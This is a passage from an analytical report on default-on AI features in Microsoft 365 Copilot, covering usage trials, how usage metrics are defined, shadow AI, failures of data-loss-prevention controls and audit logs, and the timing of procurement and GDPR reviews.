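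The largest randomised study, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), ran from September 2023 to October 2024 and followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each. Every firm recruited suitable staff, and about half of those staff, chosen at random, received Copilot. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, measured behaviour using the software's activity records.

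Of the workers with Copilot, 91% used it at least once, but only 1.6% used it every week. The average worker used it in 41% of weeks. The share of workers using it each week peaked at 55% just after they received it and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced that by 1.3 hours. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours for workers who became regular users because they had a licence, with regular use defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Both figures describe the same saving, averaged over everyone in the first case and over only those regular users, roughly 36% of workers (1.3 divided by 3.6), in the second.

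The researchers counted an email session as over after 15 minutes without the person opening another email. This is more objective than asking people, but the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote, so they don't know whether the emails got better or worse. Workers did not spend less time in meetings, although they used Copilot most in Teams. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), reported that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many others.

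The UK government's trials in late 2024 relied more on what staff reported. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees over three months, with licences allocated to departments in proportion to staff numbers. Participants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*.

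The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was smaller and more sceptical. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random, and studied the results through diaries, interviews, observed tasks and Microsoft's dashboards, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* describes. Staff saved time on written work, but some tasks took longer with Copilot, and the evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported. People made slides over seven minutes faster but then had to correct them, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

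In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that NHS England would give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial in which employees saved an average of 43 minutes a day. Microsoft did not explain how the trial measured the time saved.

| Trial | Who received Copilot | Share who used it | Time saved | Source of the time figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dillon and colleagues, 66 firms** | About half of 7,137 recruited workers | 91% at least once; 41% of weeks on average | 1.3 hours a week on email | Software activity records |
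| **UK cross-government** | 20,000 employees | 80% | 26 minutes a day | Staff estimates |
| **Department for Business and Trade** | 1,000 staff, mostly volunteers | n/a | Small savings on most tasks | Diaries and observed tasks |
| **NHS England** | n/a | n/a | 43 minutes a day | Not stated |

Over a five-day week, the email saving in the randomised study comes to about 16 minutes a day. That figure covers only email, so Copilot may have saved time elsewhere that the researchers did not detect. Still, the lowest figure comes from activity records, and the higher ones from staff estimates or an unexplained method. People who like a tool may well overestimate how much time it saves them.

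### What the trials leave out

None of these trials tested what happens when a company switches AI on without telling staff. In the randomised study, Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, which could buy only 300 licences each at the time and had to find staff willing to take part. Some firms ran training sessions. All were large companies that wanted to try Copilot early, yet average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

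The firm a person worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in use, more than twice as much as how that person had worked before the trial. Industry explained less than a fifth as much as the firm did. The researchers suspected that training and management accounted for the differences between firms, but could not measure either. Access alone does not seem to be enough to get staff to use the software, and a feature that arrives in an update comes without training or a manager who asked for it.

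The Department for Business and Trade's randomly chosen staff are the closest match to people who receive AI without asking for it. But only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, so even this evidence over-represents people who were willing to take part.

A hypothetical example using figures from two studies illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that half of all employers would turn on a chat assistant if it were off by default, and that 86% would leave it on if it were on by default, as in the pension study. Suppose also that 37% of staff use it each week at employers that would turn it on themselves, as at the end of the randomised study. With the assistant off by default, half of all staff would have access, and 18.5% of all staff would use it each week.

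Turning the assistant on by default raises access by 36 percentage points, to 86% of staff. If the additional staff use it as much as those who already had access, weekly use rises by 13 points, to about 32%. If they use it as little as workers at the least active firm in the study, weekly use rises by only about two points, to about 21%. The time saved would differ by about as much, because it is the regular users who save time.

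Microsoft seems to recognise the problem. It wrote in *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) that the most common way to deploy AI is still to "give everyone the same tool and let them figure it out", and that the organisations getting the most distinctive results start from particular jobs. The Information reported that Microsoft has also offered some large customers money for training when they buy many Copilot seats. One was the City of Raleigh, North Carolina, whose chief information officer wanted to be sure that people were "actually using the technology that we're paying for".

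Microsoft reports that 687 of its own sellers who used specialised AI agents brought in 9.4% more revenue per head than colleagues who used Copilot little. Good sellers may be quicker to adopt new tools, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the AI caused.

### Seats, access and active use

Microsoft first published a figure for paid Copilot licences in January 2026, when it said it had sold 15 million, equal to 3.3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). By July it had sold over 30 million, or about 7%. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that many customers were getting discounts of 20% to 40%, so some of the growth reflects lower prices.

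Microsoft gave no new seat count for Copilot in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), but it had 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, according to Redmond (2026) in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. July's figure of 30 million Copilot licences equals 6.4% of those seats, although the true share is probably higher by now. Nadella said that daily users of Copilot had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but he didn't give the starting number (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

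Other published figures count different things, and some are much larger.

| Figure | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| **900 million a month**, October 2025 | Microsoft | Users of AI features in any Microsoft product |
| **150 million a month**, October 2025 | Microsoft | Users of all its Copilots, including those for consumers and developers |
| **450 million**, January 2026 | Microsoft | Commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers, with or without Copilot |
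| **6 million a day**, February 2026 | Sensor Tower | Users of Copilot |
| **82 million a day**, February 2026 | Sensor Tower | Users of Gemini |
| **Over 30 million**, July 2026 | Microsoft | Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licences, used or not |

The first two figures are from a Microsoft earnings call (2025). CNBC reported the Sensor Tower estimates, and UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* repeated them. These estimates don't separate office workers from people using the apps at home, so they can't be used to determine how many Workspace customers use Gemini. Counting paying customers would not help either, because Workspace customers pay for Gemini whether or not they use it.

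Employees can be counted as "active" users after very little use. In the usage report for administrators, Microsoft counts an employee as active if they tried at least one Copilot feature during the chosen period, which can be as long as 180 days. Opening the chat pane doesn't count, but sending a single prompt does. Opening the AI notes from a recorded Teams meeting also counts, so if a company has automatic notes on, staff can become active users by reading notes they didn't ask for about a meeting they missed.

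Microsoft has also widened the definition. On 1 July 2025 it began counting use of the web version of Copilot Chat in Outlook and Teams. In December 2025 it added people who view certain documents generated by its meeting assistant. A company that compared its figures from before and after those dates could see growth even if its staff had not changed what they did.

On the July 2026 call, Microsoft defined "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, and said that new customers now reach it in days instead of months. If every worker had a 41% chance of using Copilot in any given week (the average in the randomised study), about 88% would use it at least once in four weeks. The actual monthly figure would be lower because some people use it constantly and others never do, but a company could still pass 80% while fewer than half its staff used Copilot in a typical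 week.

Microsoft also stated that average weekly engagement with Copilot is "on par with Outlook and Teams", but it did not define engagement or give a count, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* gave a much lower estimate, that 20% to 30% of people with paid licences use Copilot each week. It attributed this to unnamed "enterprise surveys", so the figure is weak evidence against Microsoft's claim.

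Default-on features make these numbers even harder to compare. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff has 100 Copilot licences, and 40 of those people use it each week. Its vendor then switches on a basic assistant for everyone else, and 90 of those 900 staff use it each week. Access has grown tenfold and weekly users have more than tripled to 130, but the share of people with access who use AI each week has fallen from 40% to 13%. A vendor reporting the growth in access and users and a critic reporting the fall in the usage rate would both be accurate.

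Journalists also confuse access with use. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot* cited a report that only 3.3% of people who access Copilot Chat pay for the full version. That percentage is 15 million licences divided by all 450 million subscribers, most of whom may never have opened Copilot Chat. The share of Chat users who pay could be several times higher.

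### Does a built-in assistant reduce shadow AI?

The best argument for having AI on by default is data protection. If staff want AI and their employer doesn't provide it, some will use their own accounts. A trainee at an accountancy firm might paste a client's letter into a personal chatbot, under terms the firm has never seen. An assistant built into the office suite is covered by the firm's existing contract, and administrators may be able to monitor and restrict its use. The argument is strongest for small firms, where otherwise nobody would choose and set up an approved tool.

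There is good evidence that staff start using AI without waiting for their employers. Dillon and colleagues cite a representative survey by Blandin, Bick and Deming in which 24% of US workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that 41% of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. Workers report more use than firms do, which suggests that many started before their employer had a policy. But these surveys measured use at work, some of which employers may have approved.

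The argument also requires people to stop using their own tools once they have an approved one, and there is much less evidence for that. In the randomised study, workers in both groups could use ChatGPT or any other tool, but the researchers recorded only Copilot use, so they could not tell whether Copilot replaced other AI or added to it.

Recon Analytics, a market research firm, surveyed more than 150,000 people in the US. The share of paying Copilot subscribers who preferred Copilot fell between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Futurism's *Abandon Ship*, which took the figures from the Wall Street Journal. The comparison covers only preferences, and the survey did not measure whether employers had approved the alternatives. It suggests, though, that people with a licence may keep using a tool they like better. Microsoft's new limits on the included Copilot Chat could add to this,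 since an employee who reaches the limit mid-task still has a chatbot on their phone.

In a hypothetical firm of 100 staff, 30 use personal AI accounts for work. When the vendor switches on a built-in assistant, ten of the 30 move to it completely, ten use both, and ten carry on as before. Another 20 people who had never used AI at work start using the assistant, bringing its users to 40. The number of people using unapproved tools falls from 30 to 20, which is an improvement, but the total number using AI on company data rises from 30 to 50.

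Whether the firm is safer depends on what those people do and what the assistant can reach. A personal chatbot receives only what an employee enters, whereas a built-in assistant may be able to search every file the employee has permission to open. A survey limited to the approved assistant would count 40 users, which could easily be presented as a success. To measure the effect on shadow AI, the firm would need to record visits to outside AI services before and after the change, and ideally how much text people sent them. Even then, it would miss use on personal phones.

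Built-in AI can also be shadow AI, meaning AI that the employer has not approved. An employer that signed a contract for email and spreadsheets in 2023 has not meaningfully approved AI drafting in 2026 if it never reviewed the feature. Staff who move from a personal chatbot to an unreviewed built-in one have better contractual protection, but their employer still hasn't decided what they may use it for.

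An organisation that wants to give staff a safe alternative can turn on an opt-in feature. Shadow AI is therefore an argument for default-on only where the organisation would otherwise do nothing. Staff at such organisations may benefit, but these organisations are also the least likely to have checked who can open which files.

### Randomising tenants

To test the effect of defaults directly, a vendor about to release a feature could randomly assign whole tenants that have not configured it to three groups. The vendor would switch the feature on for one group, leave it off for another, and require administrators in the third to choose before they can continue. All three would get the same notice on the same day. The third group would extend the organ donation experiment to administrators, and those administrators' choices would be the best available measure of what customers want.

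The vendor would then follow the tenants for at least six months, because early enthusiasm faded in the randomised study. It would record how many administrators made a choice, how many staff used the feature each week, how much the feature cost in licences and credits, and how much help-desk time it took. It would also need the customers' help to count visits to outside AI services and incidents in which data reached the wrong person. Existing evaluations have had narrower aims. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) chose daily time saved, job satisfaction and work quality as the main measures for its Copilot trial.

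Incidents would be the hardest outcome to measure, because an organisation that checks more carefully finds more of them. Administrators who deliberately turned on a feature may watch it more closely than those who never noticed it was on. The researchers would have to run the same audit in every group, or features switched on by default could appear safer only because they were checked less.

The study would need many tenants, since people in one organisation behave alike. If the employer accounts for a quarter of the variation in use, as it roughly did in the randomised study, 10,000 staff in 100 tenants provide about as much information as 390 unrelated people. The same 10,000 staff spread over 1,000 tenants provide about as much as 3,100. Detecting rare events would take even more tenants. If 1% of tenants have a serious incident in a year with the feature off and 2% with it on, the researchers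 would need about 2,300 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Few customers could run such a study, but a large vendor could run one during an ordinary rollout, because vendors already release features in stages. A reseller with several hundred clients could measure use and administrators' choices, though probably not incidents.

Microsoft's existing defaults offer a cheaper approximation to an experiment. European tenants created after 25 March 2026 started with looser settings than earlier ones, both for Claude in office applications and for processing data abroad at busy times. A company that signed up on 24 March is unlikely to differ much from one that signed up on the 26th, so comparing how many tenants in each group have since changed the settings would give a good estimate of how far administrators follow a default. The comparison could not separate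 the two settings' effects on use or incidents, because both changed on the same date. Only Microsoft has the records needed to make it.

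## Incident reports: when controls over built-in AI failed

The evidence on failures consists of separate faults that customers or researchers happened to notice. In the best-documented case, customers found in January 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising emails that staff had labelled confidential, although administrators had set a policy to prevent this.

### The confidential-email fault

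Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft acknowledged it on 3 February in service health advisory CW1226324, blamed a "code issue", and was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The wider public learned of it on 18 February from the news site Bleeping Computer, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. Microsoft expected to finish the repair by 24 February.

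The protection was meant to work as follows:

1. A person or an automatic rule gives the email a sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that software can use to apply restrictions.
2. An administrator writes a data loss prevention (DLP) policy naming the labels whose content Copilot must not process. Without such a policy, a label that doesn't encrypt the email leaves Copilot free to read it.
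3. When someone asks a question, Copilot searches the material that person has permission to open.
4. If a result has one of the named labels, the policy removes Copilot's right to extract its text. Copilot can still list the item and link to it.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot Chat on its own tenant after the fix had reached it. It sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. During the fault, Copilot also extracted and summarised the text of such messages in Sent Items or Drafts.

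The inbox seems to have stayed protected. But a sent reply often includes the message it answers, so Copilot presumably had access to incoming emails in the same threads, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* pointed out.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros questioned how Microsoft had tested the policy, since confidential emails normally end up in Sent Items when people send them. It also asked whether the error had always existed or was introduced by a later change.

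The answer would determine how long the fault lasted. Counting from the first customer report, it lasted between two and five weeks, depending on when the fix reached each tenant. It can't have begun before June 2025, because Microsoft started extending the policy to emails that month, as a preview, with general availability due in August (Microsoft, 2025). The fault therefore lasted about eight months at most.

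Microsoft automatically extended existing policies to email, so an administrator who had written a rule for documents got email protection without doing anything. This default was helpful, but some organisations may never have tested the rule on email because they had set it up for documents.

### Microsoft's reply and its critics

Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but admitted that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

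Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, replied that the user's permission was irrelevant because the organisation had forbidden the AI to process the emails. He also objected that Microsoft supplies both the AI and the controls over it, so customers had no independent check. Freestone works for Kiteworks, which sells a separate layer of controls.

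He overstated the problem when he said that organisations learned of the fault from Microsoft, since customers had reported it 13 days before the advisory, but the criticism is fair for everyone else. An administrator who checked the policy during those weeks would have found it correctly configured. A DLP policy can send alerts when it blocks something, but presumably sends none when it fails to run.

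Microsoft's reply is reasonable about access by people, because someone who wrote an email already knows what it says, but it doesn't answer the objection about processing. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI would process the client's documents, and a summary breaks that promise even if only the lawyer who wrote the email reads it. The claim that the policies "remained intact" is true only in the sense that they were still configured. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros concluded that "a policy is a policy", although it considered the exposure of drafts less serious because they are personal to the user.

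Organisations could at least investigate afterwards. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft stores prompts and responses in encrypted form, along with citations to the sources Copilot used, and administrators can search them. The audit log records that an interaction took place but not its text, so administrators have to use a different tool to find the text.

The UK's National Health Service reposted Microsoft's notice on its support portal, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. The repost shows only that the NHS warned its administrators, though Freestone took it as evidence that Copilot had processed patients' health information.

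### What labels leave open by design

Labelled content can reach Copilot even when nothing is broken. Microsoft offers several ways of restricting it, and each leaves something out.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Label without encryption or a policy** | Nothing in Copilot | Everything the user can open |
| **Label setting for Office applications** | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Teams and Copilot Chat |
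| **Label with encryption and no right to copy text** | Summaries for most readers | Summaries for the person who encrypted the item |
| **DLP policy for Copilot** | Use of labelled emails and files in answers | Calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, files uploaded into a prompt |
| **Double Key Encryption** | Copilot's access to the content | No exception listed, but the company must run its own key service |

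The setting for Office applications is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in Microsoft's administration portal. Administrators have to use PowerShell, a command-line tool, to turn it on and to find out which labels have it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). The setting also disables suggested replies and text predictions.

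Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, quotes Microsoft's warning that the content "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", including Copilot Chat. In the test in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, however, Copilot Chat listed the protected documents but could not summarise them. A customer would still be unwise to rely on the restriction in Copilot Chat, because Microsoft says it does not apply there.

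Encryption would have given little protection during the email fault. Microsoft says that people who encrypt an item always keep the right to extract its text, so Copilot can always return it to them. People's own encrypted emails sit in Sent Items and Drafts.

The DLP policy has smaller gaps too. In July 2025, Microsoft warned that the policy would not stop Copilot from using an attachment with a matching label if the email itself had no such label. None of the labels hides a file's title from search. A colleague with permission to open a document called "downsizing plan" can find it through Copilot even if Copilot can't read its contents.

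In Teams, Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect meetings and chats. Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, is a more serious exception. A DLP policy cannot stop it from summarising labelled files, and it checks only the permissions of the person who asks, so other people in the channel may read a summary of a file they aren't allowed to open. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. But Microsoft could not defend such a disclosure as it did in the email case, by saying that nobody saw anything new, even if the software was working as designed.

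Microsoft has been adding restrictions, but some arrive well after the features they restrict. One stops Copilot from using emails sent from outside the organisation. It is off by default, according to Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), and Microsoft has delayed its general availability from July 2026 to January 2027. Another, for unlabelled sensitive files and emails, is due to reach Cowork in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). That would be seven months after Cowork's full release.

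Microsoft has a sensible reason not to switch such restrictions on for everyone. Many companies do most of their business by email with outsiders, and Copilot would stop answering questions about those emails. But a firm that relies on the defaults gets the AI without the restrictions.

### Missing records and ignored settings

An audit log should show which files Copilot has opened and for whom. For at least a year, Copilot could sometimes use a file without the file appearing in the log. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed this by chance on 4 July 2025 while testing his own company's software, and reported it to Microsoft.

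According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot's behaviour changed within a week, before Microsoft had told the security researcher who reported the flaw that it was working on a fix. Microsoft later scheduled the full fix for 17 August. heise's *AI assistant* reports that another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the flaw at a conference in August 2024. An independent test in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that file names were appearing in the audit log again.

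On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. A company investigating whether a departing employee had read its client list could have searched the log, found nothing and closed the case. The repair didn't restore the missing entries, and a company that doesn't know they are missing has no reason to reopen the case.

Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a similar failure in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, found in August 2025 that the log was missing four kinds of administrative change, including changes to who could use an agent. Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October. In November Datadog found that two were again missing at least some of the time. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem, and the gap remained when Datadog published in March 2026.

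Microsoft had said this logging was "enabled by default on all tenants". A default can protect customers as well as expose them, but administrators are unlikely to check a log they have never had to set up.

Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reported in 2025 that staff could install some AI agents even though administrators had set access to no users, and that administrators had to block those agents one at a time. The evidence for this fault is thinner because the report is second-hand and includes no confirmation from Microsoft.

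### Whether default-on made a difference

The test for whether a default contributed to an incident is whether the same fault would have affected the customer if the feature had been off by default and an administrator had deliberately turned it on. If so, the default did not cause the harm.

| | Confidential emails | Copilot audit log | Copilot Studio log | Ban on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control that failed** | DLP policy | Record of files used | Record of administrative changes | "No users" setting |
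| **Who noticed** | Customers | Outside researchers | Datadog | Administrators |
| **How long it lasted** | Two to five weeks from the first report | At least a year | At least five weeks, then partly again | Not stated |
| **What customers could do meanwhile** | Withdraw Copilot or warn staff | Nothing, as Microsoft did not tell them | Search other logs for signs of activity | Block each agent separately |
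| **Licence needed** | Paid Copilot, plus E5 or an add-on for the policy | Paid Copilot | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Did default-on matter?** | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |

The customers affected by the email fault had in practice opted in to the feature. The fault occurred in Copilot Chat's "work tab", which searches company data. Bertram explains that searching this data needs a paid licence, because the Copilot Chat included in ordinary subscriptions does not read the tenant's data. In the NHS, each user needs a Copilot licence bought as an add-on, according to the NHS's *M365 Copilot Admin FAQs*. Having the Copilot app installed by default would not have exposed anyone to this fault.

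The affected customers had paid for both Copilot and the policy that failed to restrict it, and they had set that policy up. Bertram notes that a company on the E3 plan needs a further add-on to keep Copilot away from labelled emails. At January's list prices, E5 with Copilot cost $87 per user per month.

Administrators had few good options while they waited for the fix. Microsoft's tool for hiding whole SharePoint sites from Copilot doesn't cover email. A setting that turns off only the work-data features for people with paid licences didn't arrive until September 2026, according to *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* (Asböck, 2026). In February, an administrator who wanted to be safe would probably have had to take Copilot away from people who were using it for other work.

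The missing audit entries would also have affected any customer with Copilot, however it was turned on. With Copilot Studio, there was nothing to log until someone in the organisation built an agent. In these cases, the failures affected customers because the feature was in use.

The default mattered for two agents, Researcher and Analyst, although nothing malfunctioned. Microsoft deploys both to everyone with a paid Copilot licence and pins them in the application. Microsoft announced in *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* that from 15 December 2025 both would remain available in Copilot Chat even if an administrator had disabled agents for all users. Topedia Blog (2026) reported that administrators cannot remove them, though Microsoft said in its notice that the existing controls for blocking them would still work.

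An administrator who had chosen "No users" could easily believe that no one had any agents. If Researcher and Analyst had been opt-in, nobody would have had them until someone in the organisation turned them on. Turning features on by default is more likely to cause harm by giving users something the customer thought it had blocked than by causing software errors.

Switching AI features on by default may also delay the discovery of errors, if administrators more closely monitor features they chose to turn on. None of these reports compares customers who turned a feature on themselves with those who received it by default, so this remains a plausible guess.

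### What incident reports can and cannot show

The email fault proves that Copilot can use content that a correctly configured policy forbids. Measuring how often this happens would require knowing how many times the policy should have stopped Copilot and how many times it failed. Microsoft had not even confirmed how many customers were affected, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. The 15 million paid Copilot licences at the time cannot replace these figures, because they include organisations that had no such policy.

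Incident reports leave out organisations that never set up controls. If a company bought Copilot and never wrote a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, Copilot could summarise its unencrypted confidential emails every day without this counting as an incident, because no control had failed. Reports of failed controls therefore come from fairly careful customers, and their number could rise just because more customers had started using the controls.

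Faults in widely used controls are also more likely to be noticed. If 500 organisations use a control, and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing a failure in a given week, the chance that at least one notices it that week is over 99%. With only 20 organisations, the chance is about 18%, and the fault may last for months.

Much then depends on what the vendor discloses. Microsoft published its advisory to administrators about the emails 15 days before the press reported it. The audit-log flaw is publicly known mainly because Korman wrote about it himself. He had asked Microsoft for a CVE number, a public reference that lets security teams track a vulnerability. Microsoft first told him it issues these only when customers need to take action. When he pointed out that its published policy was different, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical"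 rating needed for a CVE number.

Korman accepted that this was consistent with the policy, though he disagreed with it. Microsoft also rated the Copilot Studio gap "important". A company that relied on CVE numbers to learn about flaws in its cloud software would presumably have missed both.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database entry on the audit log is based on a single report, Korman's own. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage that the OECD says does not represent its official views. The summary's claim that the fault "led to privacy breaches" goes further than Microsoft's account or the evidence in the press. Counting such entries to compare vendors would mostly measure publicity. All the cases here involve Microsoft, but that is not evidence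 that its controls fail more often than Google's, because Microsoft publishes numbered advisories and a large community of specialists tests its products.

Customers can reduce their dependence on disclosure by testing their own controls, as Underhill (2026) recommends in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. An administrator can put an invented project name in a labelled email, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros did, and ask Copilot about it. Microsoft states that a policy change can take up to four hours to take effect, and Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some newer policies took much longer. A test straight after a change may therefore give a false alarm. The administrator also has to repeat the test in each folder and application, because in January a test using only an inbox message would have passed.

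## Procurement and data-protection review: what happens when features arrive after the contract

Most organisations review software when they are about to buy it, and the review tends to start with an invoice, a new supplier or a contract that needs signing. An AI feature added to an existing subscription involves no purchase, so the review may never start, even where data-protection law requires one because of what the feature does with people's data.

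### What starts a software review

When a company wants a new AI assistant, the request normally passes through several departments. A manager justifies the cost, the security team checks how the product protects data, the privacy officer decides whether the product needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and lawyers read the contract. In much of Europe, the employer may also have to consult a works council, an elected body that represents staff.

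US federal agencies may involve even more people. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memorandum M-25-22, lists experts in purchasing, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting, data, law and programme evaluation among those likely to have an interest.

| Step | What usually starts it | Why a bundled feature misses it |
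|---|---|---|
| **Cost approval** | A purchase order | The price stays the same until renewal |
| **Security check** | A new supplier or system | The supplier passed its check years ago |
| **Privacy screening** | A form attached to the purchase request | Nobody makes a request |
| **Legal review** | A contract to sign | The existing contract already allows updates |
| **Staff consultation** | A project that managers announce | No manager started a project |

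These triggers make sense for software that somebody has to buy. A purchasing department sees every order, so checking orders is an easy way to catch new products, but the department cannot see the settings in an administrator's console.

A new company can start handling a customer's data without appearing in the customer's records. When Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, customers signed nothing and received no invoice from Anthropic, so a supplier register that lists only the companies a customer pays would not have changed.

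A lawyer will usually review the contract at renewal, but a customer that signed for three years in January 2025 may not reread it until late 2027. Metered features are easier to catch because the finance department receives the first bill. Customers are therefore least likely to review features that vendors include at a flat price.

### A review against the clock

Suppose a Dutch insurer with 2,000 staff wants to review Microsoft's plan to switch on Claude models in Copilot on 9 December 2026. The plan was public by Saturday 14 November. The length of each step below is assumed, and is fairly optimistic for a company of that size.

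| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| **16–18 November** | The administrator reads the notice and forwards it |
| **19–25 November** | The security team checks where the data goes |
| **19 November–9 December** | The privacy officer updates the DPIA |
| **9 December** | Microsoft switches the models on |
| **10–16 December** | Lawyers compare the contract terms |
| **7 January** | The works council holds its monthly meeting |
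| **8 January** | Management decides |

The decision comes 55 days after the feature is announced and 30 days after it is switched on. The work might take one person a week or two, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Having the lawyers start earlier wouldn't help much, because the DPIA would still be unfinished when the works council met on 3 December.

The insurer can avoid the problem if its administrator records a refusal on 16 November, because the review can then take as long as it needs. This requires someone with the authority to refuse before the review is finished, and a setting that lets them do so. Any staff already using Claude in Excel would lose it during the review.

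Public bodies often take much longer than the insurer. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is a 245-page DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot by two Danish government agencies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It. The first version is dated 1 December 2025, and the second, with updated content and appendices, is dated 23 February 2026. Microsoft was due to turn on Claude in Excel and PowerPoint in Europe ten weeks later.

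If an organisation's DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more in complex cases. Even eight weeks is longer than the notice Microsoft and GitHub usually gave in 2026.

### What the contract already allows

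A customer of a cloud service buys access to whatever version the vendor currently runs. The contract therefore has to let the vendor change the product. Otherwise, the vendor would need every customer's permission to fix a security hole. Google's standard Workspace agreement has long allowed commercially reasonable changes to its services, wording that covers both bug fixes and new AI assistants.

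Microsoft's product terms generally stay fixed for the length of a subscription, but Microsoft can add terms for new features. Customers accept those terms by using the features. If an administrator never opens the settings page, the first person to use a new feature may be an employee with no authority to accept terms on the company's behalf.

The 2024 version of Microsoft's standard data protection addendum requires Microsoft to let customers decline a new feature, without losing existing functions, if the feature's terms are materially worse for data protection. This right does not cover a feature that reads far more data under the same terms. The requirement may help explain why Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models only after bringing them under its own agreement.

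The addendum also affects who counts as having made the decision. Under the GDPR, the customer is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and the vendor is a "processor", which may act only on the controller's documented instructions. Under Microsoft's addendum, those instructions consist of the contract, the product documentation and the customer's configuration. On that reading, a default setting that the customer never changed is an instruction from the customer. A regulator could reasonably question whether it counts as one if no one at the company knew about it.

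### New subprocessors under Article 28

Article 28 of the GDPR bars a processor from bringing in another processor without the controller's written authorisation. The controller can approve each company separately or give a general authorisation in advance. Large cloud vendors use general authorisation, since they could hardly run a shared service if each customer approved a different list.

Under a general authorisation, the vendor must tell customers about any intended addition or replacement so that they can object. It must also impose the same data-protection obligations on the new company, and it remains liable to the customer if that company fails to meet them. But the article sets no minimum notice period and doesn't specify what happens after an objection.

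The contracts fill that gap in the vendors' favour. Microsoft's 2024 addendum lets a customer that disapproves of a new subprocessor cancel the affected subscription without penalty before the notice period ends. If the service is part of a suite, the cancellation covers the whole suite. Google's equivalent terms let customers object by ending their agreement. The Dutch insurer could therefore exercise its right to object to Anthropic as a subprocessor only by giving up the suite that 2,000 people use for email and documents.

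Microsoft's switch for Anthropic's models is much more useful to customers than their legal right under the contract, because it lets an administrator refuse the models and keep everything else. Customers have this option only as long as Microsoft chooses to provide the switch.

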